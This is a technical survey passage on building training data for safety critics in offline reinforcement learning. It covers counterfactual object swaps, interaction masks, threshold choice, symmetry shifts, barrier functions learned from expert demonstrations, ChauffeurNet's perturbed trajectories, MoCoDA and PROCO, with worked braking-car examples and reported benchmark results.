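Neither CAIAC nor RoCoDA learns whether two passive objects affect each other. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, test this by asking what would have happened if one of the objects had not been there. Object i interacts with object j in a recorded transition if

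log p(s′ⱼ | all objects) − log p(s′ⱼ | all objects except i) > ε

If cart A bumps into cart B, B's recorded motion is likely with A present and very unlikely without it, so the difference between the two likelihoods is large. If A brakes in time, B's motion is equally likely with or without A. The test therefore keeps the near-violations that causal action influence rejects.

The network that supplies these probabilities has to learn how objects move when other objects are missing. This is simple if different recordings contain different objects. Otherwise, Chuck and colleagues train a second model that predicts each object's motion from that object alone. When the second model's prediction is accurate, probably nothing else was affecting the object, so they can hide the other objects from the main network during training without making the example false.

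The test uses the next state that actually occurred. This is a problem for swaps because the next state of a new combination is only proposed, and because selecting by outcome can leave only the lucky cases, as with the slipping wheels described earlier. Chuck and colleagues also train an interaction model that predicts the test's result without the next state, which makes it more suitable for a mask.

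They compared the methods in simulation, using contacts as the ground truth for interactions. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions on test data. Half of the test examples were interactions, so always predicting "independent" would give a 50% error rate.

| Task | Removal test | Attention weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moving shapes | 4.5 | 28.6 | 13.7 |
| Six moving shapes | 7.4 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
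| Air hockey | 11.3 | 39.8 | 14.3 |
| Robot pushing a block | 5.1 | 43.7 | 6.2 |
| Kitchen | 7.2 | 21.8 | 19.7 |

The removal test did best in every task, though it only slightly beat the best alternative in the pushing task. It can miss an interaction when either of two objects would be enough to produce the same effect. If cart B rolls against two carts standing side by side, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still stops B. The test therefore detects no interaction with either cart, but a swap that moved both away would leave B standing still with nothing to stop it.

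*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) detects influence between objects by comparing predictions with and without each object and averaging the difference over states and actions. That average can be close to zero for a pair that rarely collides, even if the collisions are violent. *Causal Process Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose which objects to connect at each moment, with every connection either on or off. Its only test environment had objects that pushed each other in pairs, which is very different from a gripper holding several objects at once.

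### Why average accuracy misleads

In many of Chuck and colleagues' tasks, interactions made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data. They note that a network trained on such data is likely to ignore interactions entirely, so they sampled probable interactions more often, up to about 20% of the training examples.

Suppose 500 of 100,000 proposed swaps involve a real interaction. A mask that treats every pair as independent is 99.5% accurate but lets all 500 through. Another mask misses 10% of the interactions and wrongly rejects 1% of the other swaps. Its 50 + 995 = 1,045 errors reduce its accuracy to about 99.0%, but it lets through only 50 impossible transitions.

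Those 50 are only 0.05% of the proposed swaps, but they can be a much larger share of the unsafe examples, which are rare. If the cost function labels all 50 as unsafe, and the data contain 400 valid unsafe examples, then 50 of the 450 unsafe labels, or 11%, are false. In one such false example, cart B might roll into a shelf in the swapped data, although cart A was in its path and would have stopped it.

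A missed interaction can also produce a false safe label when A would have pushed B into the shelf but the swapped data show B standing still. Among nearly 100,000 safe labels, 50 false ones barely change the average, but they can dominate what the critic learns about carts that are almost touching if there are few other examples of that situation.

The opposite error, detecting an influence that doesn't exist, only removes a valid transition, and the loss is small if the objects were far apart. But masks are most likely to be wrong about objects that are close together, and those pairs include the near-violations that the programmer wanted swapping to produce.

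The 5.1% error for the pushing task was measured on balanced test data, so it is the average of the two error rates and doesn't show which error is more common. It could come from missing 10.2% of interactions and making no other mistakes, which would produce 51 impossible transitions if there were 500 interactions. It could also come from missing no interactions and wrongly rejecting 10.2% of the independent pairs, which would discard about 10,000 valid swaps.

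### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold on an influence score catches more interactions but rejects more valid swaps. To choose one, the programmer has to decide how many valid unsafe examples it is worth losing to keep out one impossible transition. Call this number w. The total cost of a threshold is then

w × (missed interactions) + (valid unsafe examples lost)

The table continues the example with made-up error counts, assuming that there are 500 valid unsafe examples before the mask rejects any and that every missed interaction gets an unsafe label.

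| Mask | Interactions missed | Valid unsafe examples kept | False share of unsafe labels | Cost if w = 2 | Cost if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100 | 450 | 18% | 250 | 1,050 |
| Medium | 50 | 400 | 11% | 200 | 600 |
| Strict | 10 | 250 | 4% | 270 | 350 |

The medium mask is best for w = 2, and the strict one is best whenever w is above 3.75. There is good reason to choose a high w because swaps take little compute, and a programmer who loses half of the valid examples can propose twice as many swaps. This also doubles the number of impossible transitions that get through, so their share stays the same. More swaps cannot make up for the loss if the mask is so strict that it removes a whole kind of situation, such as every pair closer than 20 cm.

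If the mask outputs a probability of interaction, then by the same reasoning the swap for a potential unsafe example should be accepted when that probability is below 1/(1 + w), which is about 9% for w = 10. The probability has to be calibrated to the real rate of interactions. A network trained on data with 20% interactions when the real rate is 0.5% overstates the odds about fiftyfold, so an output of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 2%.

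Chuck and colleagues suggest another way to set ε for the removal test. The differences in log probability should form two clusters, one near zero for independent objects and a higher one for interactions, and ε can go halfway between their centers. This needs no labels, but it ignores how harmful each of the two errors is. For safety data, it is reasonable to start at the halfway point and then lower the threshold.

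### Testing a mask on recorded interactions

The most important measurement is the share of real interactions that the mask misses. This requires recordings of interactions that were not used to train the mask or choose its threshold. Contact sensors can identify some of these interactions, and a person can label others from video. An object that moves differently from what its own past motion predicts has probably also interacted with something, but this check misses contacts that don't change the object's motion, such as a cart resting against a wall.

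A small test cannot establish a low miss rate. If a mask catches all of n independent interactions, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty interactions without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 10%, the rate that made 11% of the unsafe labels false in the example. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 interactions without a miss. Interactions from the same episode are often nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

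The programmer should also report the results separately for slow and fast approaches, and for light touches and hard impacts. If most of the recorded contacts were slow, a mask can miss every fast collision and still have a good average. To measure the share of valid near-violations that the mask wrongly rejects, the programmer can use recordings in which two objects passed closely without affecting each other.

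A good result on recordings may not carry over to swapped states, which can contain combinations no one has recorded. With a simulator, the programmer can check these directly. Armengol Urpí and colleagues reset the kitchen simulator to the start of a swapped sequence, replayed the recorded actions 50 times and measured how well the final states matched the one in the swapped data. By this measure, most of CAIAC's sequences were plausible, while most from the attention-based masks were not. For safety data, the programmer should run this check mainly on swaps that bring objects close together, since a random sample of 1,000 swaps from the example would contain only about five real interactions.

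## Moving recorded states toward the safety boundary

Swapping objects works only while they are too far apart to affect each other, so it provides few states close to a collision. A programmer can get closer to the safety boundary by altering a recorded state directly:

1. Choose a recorded state, a direction that leads toward the boundary, and a distance.
2. Check that the new state is physically possible, for example that the robot is not inside a wall.
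3. Find out where the action leads from the new state.
4. Label the new transition.

In the braking recording, the car starts 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the safety boundary at that speed is 10 m from the obstacle. Moving the car 9 m closer puts it just on the safe side of the boundary, and moving it 11 m closer puts it just past it. With both examples, a safety critic can locate the boundary to within 2 m.

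The third step is necessary because the recorded next state no longer follows from the altered state. If the programmer moves the car to 8 m but keeps the recorded next position of about 19 m, the car appears to jump 11 m backward in a tenth of a second. The critic's recursion then gives the state at 8 m, where a crash is unavoidable, almost the same value as a state from which the car can easily stop.

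### Symmetries and other shifts

On a uniform road, moving the car 12 m closer to the obstacle also moves its next position 12 m closer. The shifted car goes from 8 m to about 7 m from the obstacle, and its speed still falls to 9.5 m/s. Such a shift is a symmetry of the dynamics, meaning a change to the state (and sometimes the action) that alters the next state in a known, matching way. The programmer can therefore compute the outcome from the recording without a model.

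Shifting recorded states produces wrong data if the grip changes along the road. Suppose the car can brake at only 4 m/s² in the last 12 m before the obstacle. A single shifted transition is only slightly wrong, because it shows the speed falling to 9.5 m/s when it would really fall to 9.6. But if the programmer moves the whole recording 9 m closer, the car in the shifted copy starts 11 m from the obstacle and stops 1 m short of it, while a real car would hit it at about 3.5 m/s.

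Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, call a transition valid if it has a nonzero probability under the real dynamics and carries the correct reward. An augmentation is dynamics-invariant if it turns every valid transition into another valid one. *Guided Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2023) sets the same requirement and assumes that the user can specify a suitable transformation, so the user must know the symmetry in advance. If the augmented data is used to train a safety critic, each transition must also carry the correct cost.

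For objects on a table, *Keypoints into the Future* (2020) uses horizontal shifts and rotations about the vertical axis. Tilting the scene would not be a symmetry, because gravity would pull in a different direction relative to the table. *Invariant Transform Experience Replay* (2019) warns that a poorly chosen transformation would bias training, and describes symmetries that transform states, actions and rewards separately. If the programmer rotates a scene 90° clockwise, for example, a command to push north must become one to push east.

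Moving or turning a whole scene leaves all distances unchanged, so it never brings the robot closer to a collision. To do that, the programmer has to move the robot relative to the obstacle. This move is a symmetry only while the two do not affect each other, so the copied motion is correct only until they touch.

Moving the car 12 m toward the obstacle produces the same distances as relabeling, which moves the obstacle 12 m toward the car. Relabeling is safer because the car stays on the stretch of road where it was recorded. But the programmer has to move the state if the hazard has a fixed location, like a cliff on a known map, or isn't a place, like the speed at which a truck tips over in a curve.

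Corrado and Hanna note that dynamics-invariant augmentation may not preserve the probabilities of random outcomes. For a safety critic, the shift has to preserve these probabilities as well as produce transitions that can happen. Suppose a cart's wheels slip in 1% of stops on a dry floor and 30% of stops on a wet ramp. If a programmer copies stops from the floor to the ramp, every copied transition is valid, because a cart on the ramp sometimes slips and sometimes doesn't. But the critic will learn a slip rate of 1% for the ramp instead of 30%.

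Corrado and Hanna tested shifts in a simple navigation task, where an agent had to reach a random goal on a flat surface. Doubling the training data by moving the agent to random positions helped nearly as much as collecting eight times as much data. They also moved the goal in four tasks with a simulated robot arm. In three of these, new goals that produced no additional rewards worked as well as goals drawn at random, so most of the benefit came from the variety of situations. Those agents could still find rewards by acting, whereas a critic that trains only on recordings without violations has no source of violations except generated ones. The results therefore don't show that variety matters more than generated violations for such a critic.

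The number of generated transitions per update also mattered. In the pick-and-place task, the arm learned nothing with two per update but reached a 100% success rate with 16.

Changing the recorded speed generally requires an equation to calculate the new outcome. If the car travels at 12 m/s instead of 10 m/s and still brakes at 5 m/s², it slows to 11.5 m/s in the first step and covers 0.2 m more than before. It needs 14.4 m to stop from 12 m/s. This assumes that the braking rate does not depend on speed, which may be wrong for a heavy truck with hot brakes. For motions without a reliable equation, a simulator or a learned model has to produce the outcome.

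### How far a safe label extends

A programmer can sometimes label a shifted state without computing its outcome. Let h be a safety function, which is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Suppose h changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a recorded state x has the value h(x) = m, its margin. At a state x′ at distance d from x,

h(x′) ≥ m − L·d

This is positive as long as d is less than m/L, so every state within that distance is also safe.

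For the braking car, a suitable h is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. When the car is 20 m from the obstacle and traveling at 10 m/s, h is 10 m. Shifting the car by 1 m changes h by 1 m, so L is 1, and the car remains safe if it is shifted less than 10 m toward the obstacle.

Changing the speed is more complicated because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Between 10 and 15 m/s, an increase of 1 m/s lowers h by at most 3 m. With L = 3, the rule allows an increase of just under 3.3 m/s. The car could go 4.1 m/s faster and still stop, so using this simple guarantee means giving up some correct labels.

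The meaning of the label depends on h. If h were simply the distance to the obstacle, the margin would be 20 m, and the rule would allow a shift of 12 m. The label would correctly indicate that the car at 8 m is not touching anything, but the state is infeasible.

The rule also cannot turn a safe state into an unsafe example, because its guarantee ends at or before the boundary. It can extend an unsafe label in the same way, but only from a state the programmer already knows is unsafe. For contact, L may not exist. If a robot drives past a post, moving the robot 1 cm sideways can turn a miss into an impact at full speed. The distance to the post changes by only 1 cm, but a function that measures impact force jumps.

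The margin usually varies along a trajectory, so the permitted shift should vary too. *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (Oh, Murooka and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a robot arm that learns from a single demonstration. In one task, the arm inserts a 3 cm wide peg into a 5 cm wide hole, leaving 1 cm on each side when the peg is centered. A person marks spheres around important points of the demonstration, with a small radius near the hole and a large one in open space. Oh and colleagues contrast this with MILES, an earlier method that uses the same size everywhere and therefore explores too little of the open space.

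The robot obtains the outcomes by physically moving. For each sphere, the program picks a random point on the surface and a random rotation, with a maximum angle that grows with the sphere's radius. The robot starts from the first point of the demonstration that lies outside the sphere, moves to the new pose and records the motion. The program then reverses the recording so that it shows the robot returning to the demonstration.

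Reversal is a reasonable approximation for an arm that moves slowly through empty space. It would be wrong for the braking car, since the reverse of braking is accelerating. It would also be wrong for an arm that pushes a cup, because the reversed recording would show the cup following the gripper backward.

Oh and colleagues report much higher success rates than with human demonstrations alone. Their method is designed to avoid collisions, so it would provide a safety critic with useful near misses but no violations.

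### Treating the edge of safe data as unsafe

Recordings of safe behavior cover only part of the space of possible states. If an expert never goes beyond a certain point, a programmer could treat the states beyond it as unsafe. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, do this to train a control barrier function, a safety function h with an extra condition on the dynamics. In every state of the region it covers, some action must satisfy

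rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A controller that always chooses such an action keeps the system in the set where h is at least zero.

Robey and colleagues assume that the equation for the dynamics is known. They train h in three steps:

1. Draw a small ball around every recorded state. Together, the balls form the region that the demonstrations cover.
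2. Sample states from a thin layer around this region and label them as unsafe.
3. Find a function h that is clearly positive at the expert's states and clearly negative at the sampled ones, and for which the expert's actions satisfy the condition above.

The sampled states need no action or next state, so this method skips the third step of the general procedure, but it needs enough samples to leave no gaps in the layer. If h is at most −m at every sampled state and changes by at most L per unit of distance, every point in the layer must be closer than m/L to a sample. In a test with two state variables, m was 0.3 and the samples were about 0.033 apart, so h could change by up to 9 per unit of distance.

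This applies the same margin rule to the learned function. It proves that h is negative everywhere in the layer, but not that the states there are dangerous.

The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If samples must be a tenth of each variable's range apart, two variables require about 100 samples, and the six variables that describe two aircraft in another test require about a million. Robey and colleagues point out that fewer are needed in practice because demonstrations concentrate on a small part of the state space.

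In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extend the method to systems whose dynamics and state are only approximately known, such as a car that estimates its position from camera images. They assume that the error in each has a known upper bound, and they make the condition on h stricter to allow for these errors. As in the earlier work, they leave a buffer between the safe and unsafe examples so that h does not have to change too abruptly. A wider buffer allows h to be smoother but shrinks the set it certifies as safe.

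The obvious objection is that the edge of the data isn't the safety boundary. In the two-variable test, a state was safe if neither variable exceeded 1. The expert circled the origin at a distance of about 0.3, and the samples labeled unsafe lay on two circles with radii of 0.1 and 0.5. The states on the inner circle were labeled unsafe because the expert had gone around them, even though they were all at least 0.9 from the limit and the expert's own path came within about 0.7 of it.

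Robey and colleagues offer a partial solution. An unvisited region needs no unsafe samples if every path from it to a real hazard passes through the certified safe set, where the controller can intervene. The center of the ring meets this condition, but states outside the ring may not.

The usual reply to the objection is that the error is cautious, since a controller that avoids a safe place may take a longer route but won't cause an accident. This is a good defense of the full method, because the balls must lie inside the known safe region and the condition on h excludes states from which the system could not stay safe. If a programmer adopts only the labels, the error may no longer be cautious. For example, when a supervisor stops a robot just before a collision, the last recorded state may already be infeasible, yet it would be labeled safe because it is in the data.

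A cautious label can also cause harm when every option looks unsafe. If the recorded drivers never used the hard shoulder of a highway, a critic trained on these labels would rate swerving onto the shoulder as a violation, just like hitting the truck ahead. The labels also don't measure probability, so a critic trained on them as ordinary costs will overestimate the risk of any safe state the expert happened to avoid.

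### Inferring what the expert avoided

Another method, in-distribution barrier functions by Castañeda and colleagues, is based on unusual actions instead of unusual states. As Yang and Sibai (2025) describe it in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, a network first learns which actions the expert tends to choose in each state. The program then simulates actions that the expert would be unlikely to choose and labels the resulting states unsafe. This keeps the system close to familiar data, but an unusual action isn't necessarily dangerous. If the recorded drivers always braked gently, a state that follows hard braking could be labeled unsafe, even though hard braking is the most cautious action.

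Yang and Sibai instead look for regions that the expert avoided but would otherwise have entered. They assume a known reference controller that pursues the task without regard to safety, for example by driving straight to the goal. If this controller would enter a region that the expert went around, the region is probably unsafe. A region's absence from the data is little evidence of danger when the controller wouldn't have gone there either.

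In each round, their algorithm simulates the reference controller with a filter that blocks actions currently considered unsafe. A classifier then learns to distinguish the simulated states from the expert's states, which updates the filter. After the last round, the classifier labels a new set of simulated trajectories, and the algorithm uses these labels to train the barrier function.

This method can still be too cautious. Suppose the reference controller drives toward the obstacle at a constant 10 m/s, and the expert always starts braking 15 m away. The classifier will then label full-speed states between 15 m and 10 m as unsafe, although the car could still stop. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the inferred constraint is conservative if the expert deviates from the reference controller for reasons other than safety.

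Yang and Sibai also cite a proof that, under ideal conditions, inference of this kind finds exactly the states from which no policy can avoid failure, so the classifier would identify these infeasible states as well as the violations themselves. The proof requires an expert who behaves as randomly as the constraint permits or who performs several tasks under the same constraint. In four simulated environments, including a car and a quadrotor, Yang and Sibai's barrier functions did better than the in-distribution method and Lindemann and colleagues' method, and about as well as barrier functions trained on the true labels. The expert data came from controllers that used known barrier functions, and such controllers fit the method's assumptions better than a human driver would.

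In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a barrier function without the expert's actions or a reference controller. As a robot learns to imitate the expert, the barrier function learns to be positive on the expert's states and negative on the robot's. They found that it could recognize obstacles in new arrangements, in simulation and on a real robot. Labeling all the robot's states unsafe is plausible early in training, when it drives badly. But as the robot improves, its states become similar to the expert's, and the same state gets both labels. The method also requires the robot to practice, so it cannot work from recordings alone.

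### Perturbed driving in ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), an early driving system, took the opposite approach and moved recorded trajectories into collisions. Its network was trained on about 60 days of human driving to predict the car's path from an overhead picture of the road. With imitation alone, the simulated car sometimes got stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it.

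ChauffeurNet created new examples by moving the midpoint of a piece of recorded trajectory by up to 0.5 m along each axis and changing the car's heading there by up to 60°. It then fitted a smooth curve through the original start, the new midpoint and the original end. It discarded curves that bent too sharply, but kept those on which the car hit another vehicle or left the road.

The rotation can bring the car into another lane more easily than the shift can. A car that is 2 m wide and 4.5 m long, in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, stays inside the lane after a sideways shift of 0.5 m. If it turns by 60° instead, its corners reach about 2.4 m to each side of the lane's center, or about 0.7 m past the lane's edge.

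A limit on sharpness is only a rough check of whether a car could follow the curve. The check also has to include speed, because a faster car needs more sideways acceleration on the same curve. On a curve with a radius of 20 m, a car at 10 m/s needs 5 m/s², which good tires can provide on a dry road. At 20 m/s it needs 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, so an ordinary car would slide.

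The collisions made two additional losses useful for training. These losses measured how much the car's predicted outline overlapped with other vehicles and with areas off the road. Without the altered trajectories, the collision loss would have helped only early in training, because the network would soon have learned to imitate drivers who never crashed. But the ordinary imitation loss still rewarded the network for copying the altered paths, including those that led to a collision, so Bansal and colleagues gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight. In the final version, they also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of all examples.

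They tested each addition in 20 simulated variations of every situation:

| Training | Collisions with a parked car | Recovery from a bad starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half | Never |
| With altered trajectories | About half | At least the slower half of starts |
| With additional losses as well | About half | At least the slower half of starts |
| With half the weight on imitation | About half | Always |
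| With imitation switched off at random | 10% | Always |

Altered trajectories alone helped the car return to its lane but did little to prevent it from hitting the parked car. The collision examples helped prevent this only when the network had to imitate them less often. Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, because the car approached too fast in some variations. The final version was not better in every situation. Behind a slow car, it twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

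ChauffeurNet trained a driving policy. A safety critic would also need the action at each step, but the fitted curve gives only positions, so the programmer would have to compute the steering and braking needed to follow it. The conflict with imitation would disappear, though, because a critic can learn that a path leads to a collision without copying it.

Mirkhani, Khamidehi and Rezaee (2024), in *Augmenting Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios while Preserving Similarity to Expert Trajectories*, object that random shifts can produce movements unlike any expert's. They instead rotate and scale one recorded maneuver to fit the start and end of a similar one. In difficult highway scenes, the new data reduced the share of runs with a collision from 75.4% to 68.0%.

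Scaling is not a symmetry, however, because a maneuver that becomes 1.5 times as large but takes the same time requires 1.5 times the speed and acceleration. Mirkhani and colleagues propose limits on acceleration, but the version they tested checked the new trajectories only for collisions and discarded those that collided. To supply a critic with violations, it would have to keep them. Even then, the labels would assume that the other drivers would stay on their recorded paths as the car came toward them.

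## Generating violations with a learned model of the dynamics

When no symmetry or equation gives the outcome of an altered state, a programmer can train a network on the recordings to predict it. The network can then predict next states for situations nobody recorded, including violations. The new labels are correct only if the predictions are accurate in those situations, which is hard to check with recordings that contain no violations.

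### Predicting new combinations of objects

CoDA cannot swap two carts that share a conveyor belt, because the belt's motor influences both of them. Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, removed this restriction by predicting next states instead of copying them. Model-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation, or MoCoDA, has three steps:

1. Generate new combinations of a state and an action.
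2. Predict the next state for each combination with a learned model.
3. Label the new transitions for the task and train an off-policy agent on them, with or without the recordings.

The first step uses each object's parent set, which contains everything that influences the object's next state. For carts A and B, this is the cart's own state and the speed of the belt they share. The program fits a distribution to the recordings and draws a state for A together with a belt speed. It then draws a state for B given the same belt speed. Each cart is therefore in a situation like those in the recordings, but the recordings may not contain that combination of A and B.

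The model in the second step is factored, meaning it predicts each object's next state only from that object's parent set. A mask determines the parent sets, and Pitis and colleagues assume that the user already has this mask.

A factored model needs much less data. If each of two carts can be in 100 positions, an unfactored model has to learn the outcomes of 10,000 combinations, while a factored one has to learn only 100 outcomes per cart. Pitis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for problems with finitely many states. With k separate mechanisms, the number of transitions a factored model needs grows roughly with the kth root of the number an unfactored model needs, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of mechanisms and different masks.

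MoCoDA handles shared influences that swapping cannot, but its proof requires enough recordings of every parent set in the new combination. Carts that touch each other belong to the same parent set, so the recordings must contain touching carts before the model can predict what happens to them.

An experiment in the square arena that Creager used for CoDA shows why the usual accuracy test can be misleading. The table gives the mean squared prediction error, multiplied by 100.

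| Model | Situations like the recordings | New combinations | Five-step rollouts with random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfactored | 0.14 | 0.95 | 2.41 |
| Factored according to the local mask | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.47 |

The unfactored model was more accurate than the factored model on familiar data but less accurate everywhere else, so a programmer who compared their errors on held-out recordings would have picked the wrong one. The random rollouts also went outside the region where either model was reliable.

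In a harder test, a simulated robot had to sweep two boxes to one side of a table with a long hook. In the million recorded transitions, it swept only one box and left the other in the middle. The hook can influence both boxes, so their parent sets overlap. An offline algorithm trained only on the recordings succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. MoCoDA raised this to 38.7%, and to 84.0% when Pitis and colleagues also selected the new data so that all combinations of box positions were about equally common. The same selection with an unfactored model gave only 26.0%.

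The mask in this test was a handwritten rule that treated the boxes as independent if they were more than 5 cm apart. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their generator ignored the rule when drawing new states, so some of them had colliding boxes, for which the model lacked suitable training data. Most of these states were impossible because the boxes overlapped, but the robot still did well. A safety critic for collisions would be more sensitive to this shortcut because it would learn from exactly those states.

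They also divided the model's predicted standard deviation by three to avoid unlikely next states. This is risky for safety data, because rare outcomes may be the ones that cause violations. Suppose a car stops 1 m short of an obstacle on average, and its stopping point follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. It would hit the obstacle in about 2.3% of stops. Dividing the standard deviation by three lowers the predicted rate to about one in a billion.

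MoCoDA samples entire transitions from scratch and does not infer the chance events of a recorded episode. Pitis and colleagues therefore note that, despite its name, the method does not perform counterfactual reasoning in the strict sense. This is not a disadvantage for a safety critic, because the critic is meant to estimate the average outcome.

The critic cannot be factored in the same way, because objects that are independent now may collide later, as in the billiards example. MoCoDA therefore factors only the one-step predictions and trains the value function on complete scenes. (Pitis and colleagues offer this argument as a hypothesis about complex systems, since some objects never meet.)

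### Steps of PROCO

MoCoDA gives next states but does not determine which of them are violations. PROCO (Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation), the method that Xue and colleagues developed for violation-free recordings, also generates the labels:

1. A language model writes a deliberately strict cost function from a description of the constraint.
2. The program checks this function on 100 real unsafe samples and on the safe recordings, and requests changes if necessary.
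3. The accepted function relabels the safe recordings.
4. Several networks learn the dynamics from the safe recordings.
5. The program starts short rollouts from recorded states and keeps only those with a violation.
6. A critic learns from the relabeled recordings and the rollouts which states are infeasible.
7. An existing offline method trains a policy on the recorded transitions, using this critic.

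Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) had already proposed, in *When to Trust Your Model*, replacing a few long rollouts from the start of the task with many short ones from recorded states, so that errors have less time to build up. Their first theoretical bound was best at a rollout length of zero, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how fast the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data, and a revised bound based on such measurements favors short rollouts if the model is accurate enough.

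### A deliberately strict cost function

In one of PROCO's tasks, a robot pushes a box and must stay more than 0.3 m from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The state contains distance readings in 16 directions. Xue and colleagues gave the language model this information and told it to count situations close to a violation as unsafe too.

The first function set a limit of 0.3 m for hazards and 0.45 m for pillars. It flagged 2% of the safe recordings, but Xue and colleagues wanted it to flag between 10% and 30%. After this feedback, the language model raised the limits to 0.60 m and 0.75 m, which flagged 40%. The final version used 0.45 m and 0.60 m.

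The function also has to flag all 100 unsafe samples. This was difficult in a walking task with a speed limit of about 2.34, because the state gives only the speed at the end of each step and the robot may have been faster during the step. A 5% safety margin caught 98 of the samples and a 10% margin caught 99, so the language model raised the margin to 15%. The program allows ten requests and then takes the best function so far.

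Applying the strict function to the recordings relabels them with a larger forbidden region. Some states labeled "unsafe" violate only the stricter constraint, so the critic learns to predict close approaches as well as real violations. The strict function also reduces how far ahead the model has to predict. In the braking example, the car at 8 m and 10 m/s hits the obstacle after about 11 steps of full braking. If the cost function flags everything within 3 m of the obstacle, the car reaches a flagged state after only 6 steps. The recorded data also covers some of the flagged region, so the dynamics model has been trained on similar states. But the safety boundary moves from 10 m to 13 m, so a car at 12 m counts as infeasible although it could stop.

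Xue and colleagues note that a person could write the function instead. Either way, the state must contain the quantities the constraint refers to. PROCO cannot yet use camera images, because using a vision model to check every sample would take too much computation.

### Rollouts and the feasibility value

PROCO trains seven networks to predict the next state and keeps the five most accurate on held-out safe recordings. At each step of a rollout, the current policy picks an action, PROCO adds random noise to it, and one of the five networks, chosen at random, predicts the next state. PROCO labels the step a violation if the cost function flags any of the five networks' predictions. Rollouts are one step long by default. In one task, generating and labeling all the rollouts took about two minutes of computing time.

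The critic predicts a feasibility value, which comes from a method called FISOR (Feasibility-guided Safe Offline RL). Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, start from a violation score g(s), which is positive if the state s violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. The feasibility value V(s) is the highest score that will occur from s onward if the agent follows the policy that keeps this maximum lowest. If V(s) is positive, even this policy cannot avoid a violation, so s violates the constraint or is infeasible. The critic learns V with the recursion

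Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · max{g(s), V(s′)}

where V(s′) is the lowest Q of any action available in s′. Unlike a critic that averages over the recorded behavior, this one does not count a state as infeasible merely because most drivers went on to crash, provided that the data show an action that avoids the crash.

Discounting can still hide a violation. Suppose g is 1 for a violation and −1 otherwise. For the car at 8 m, 11 steps from an unavoidable crash, the recursion gives −1 + 2γ¹¹. This is 0.79 with γ = 0.99 but −0.37 with γ = 0.9, and the negative value would wrongly mark the state as feasible.

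Searching for the lowest Q among all actions is dangerous offline, because the network may greatly underestimate the risk of actions absent from the data. Zheng and colleagues therefore fit V with a squared error that, at a setting of 0.9, weights Q values below V nine times as heavily as those above it. V then settles near the lowest Q values among actions in the data. FISOR then trains its policy to maximize reward in feasible states and minimize violations in infeasible ones.

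FISOR and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) both assume that the dataset contains safe and unsafe trajectories. PROCO uses its rollouts to supply missing violations. For generated transitions, it also replaces V(s′) with the highest value among the five networks' predicted next states. If four networks predict that the car stops in time and one predicts a crash, the critic learns from the crash.

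Discarding the harmless rollouts would badly distort an estimated probability, as pairing did with forbidden regions. It would distort the feasibility value less, because that value depends on whether some action avoids a violation, not on how often violations happen.

### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks from the simulator Safety-Gymnasium. In 12 navigation tasks, a simple robot or a car pressed buttons, reached goals or pushed a box among hazards. In the other five, simulated bodies earned reward for moving fast but had to stay within a speed limit. They removed all violations from existing recordings and combined PROCO with three base methods. LSPC trains a generative network to propose safe actions, then searches among them for high reward. CAPS trains a policy with several outputs and picks one that meets the cost limit.

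| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |

Rewards are on a scale from the lowest to the highest return in the recordings. Xue and colleagues divided each total cost by 10 and counted a task as safe if the average result was at most 1. A "safe" policy may therefore have an average cost of up to 10 per episode, although the method aims for zero.

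A policy that copied the actions in the safe recordings had an average cost of 4.44 and was safe in none of the tasks. Small deviations can lead such a policy into unfamiliar states, and it has learned nothing about which deviations are dangerous.

PROCO made policies safer, but they earned much less reward. With FISOR as the base method, the reward was below 0.1 in nine of the 17 tasks, so some of these policies probably avoid violations partly by doing very little. Some loss is expected, since FISOR alone earned its higher reward with policies that broke the constraint in every task.

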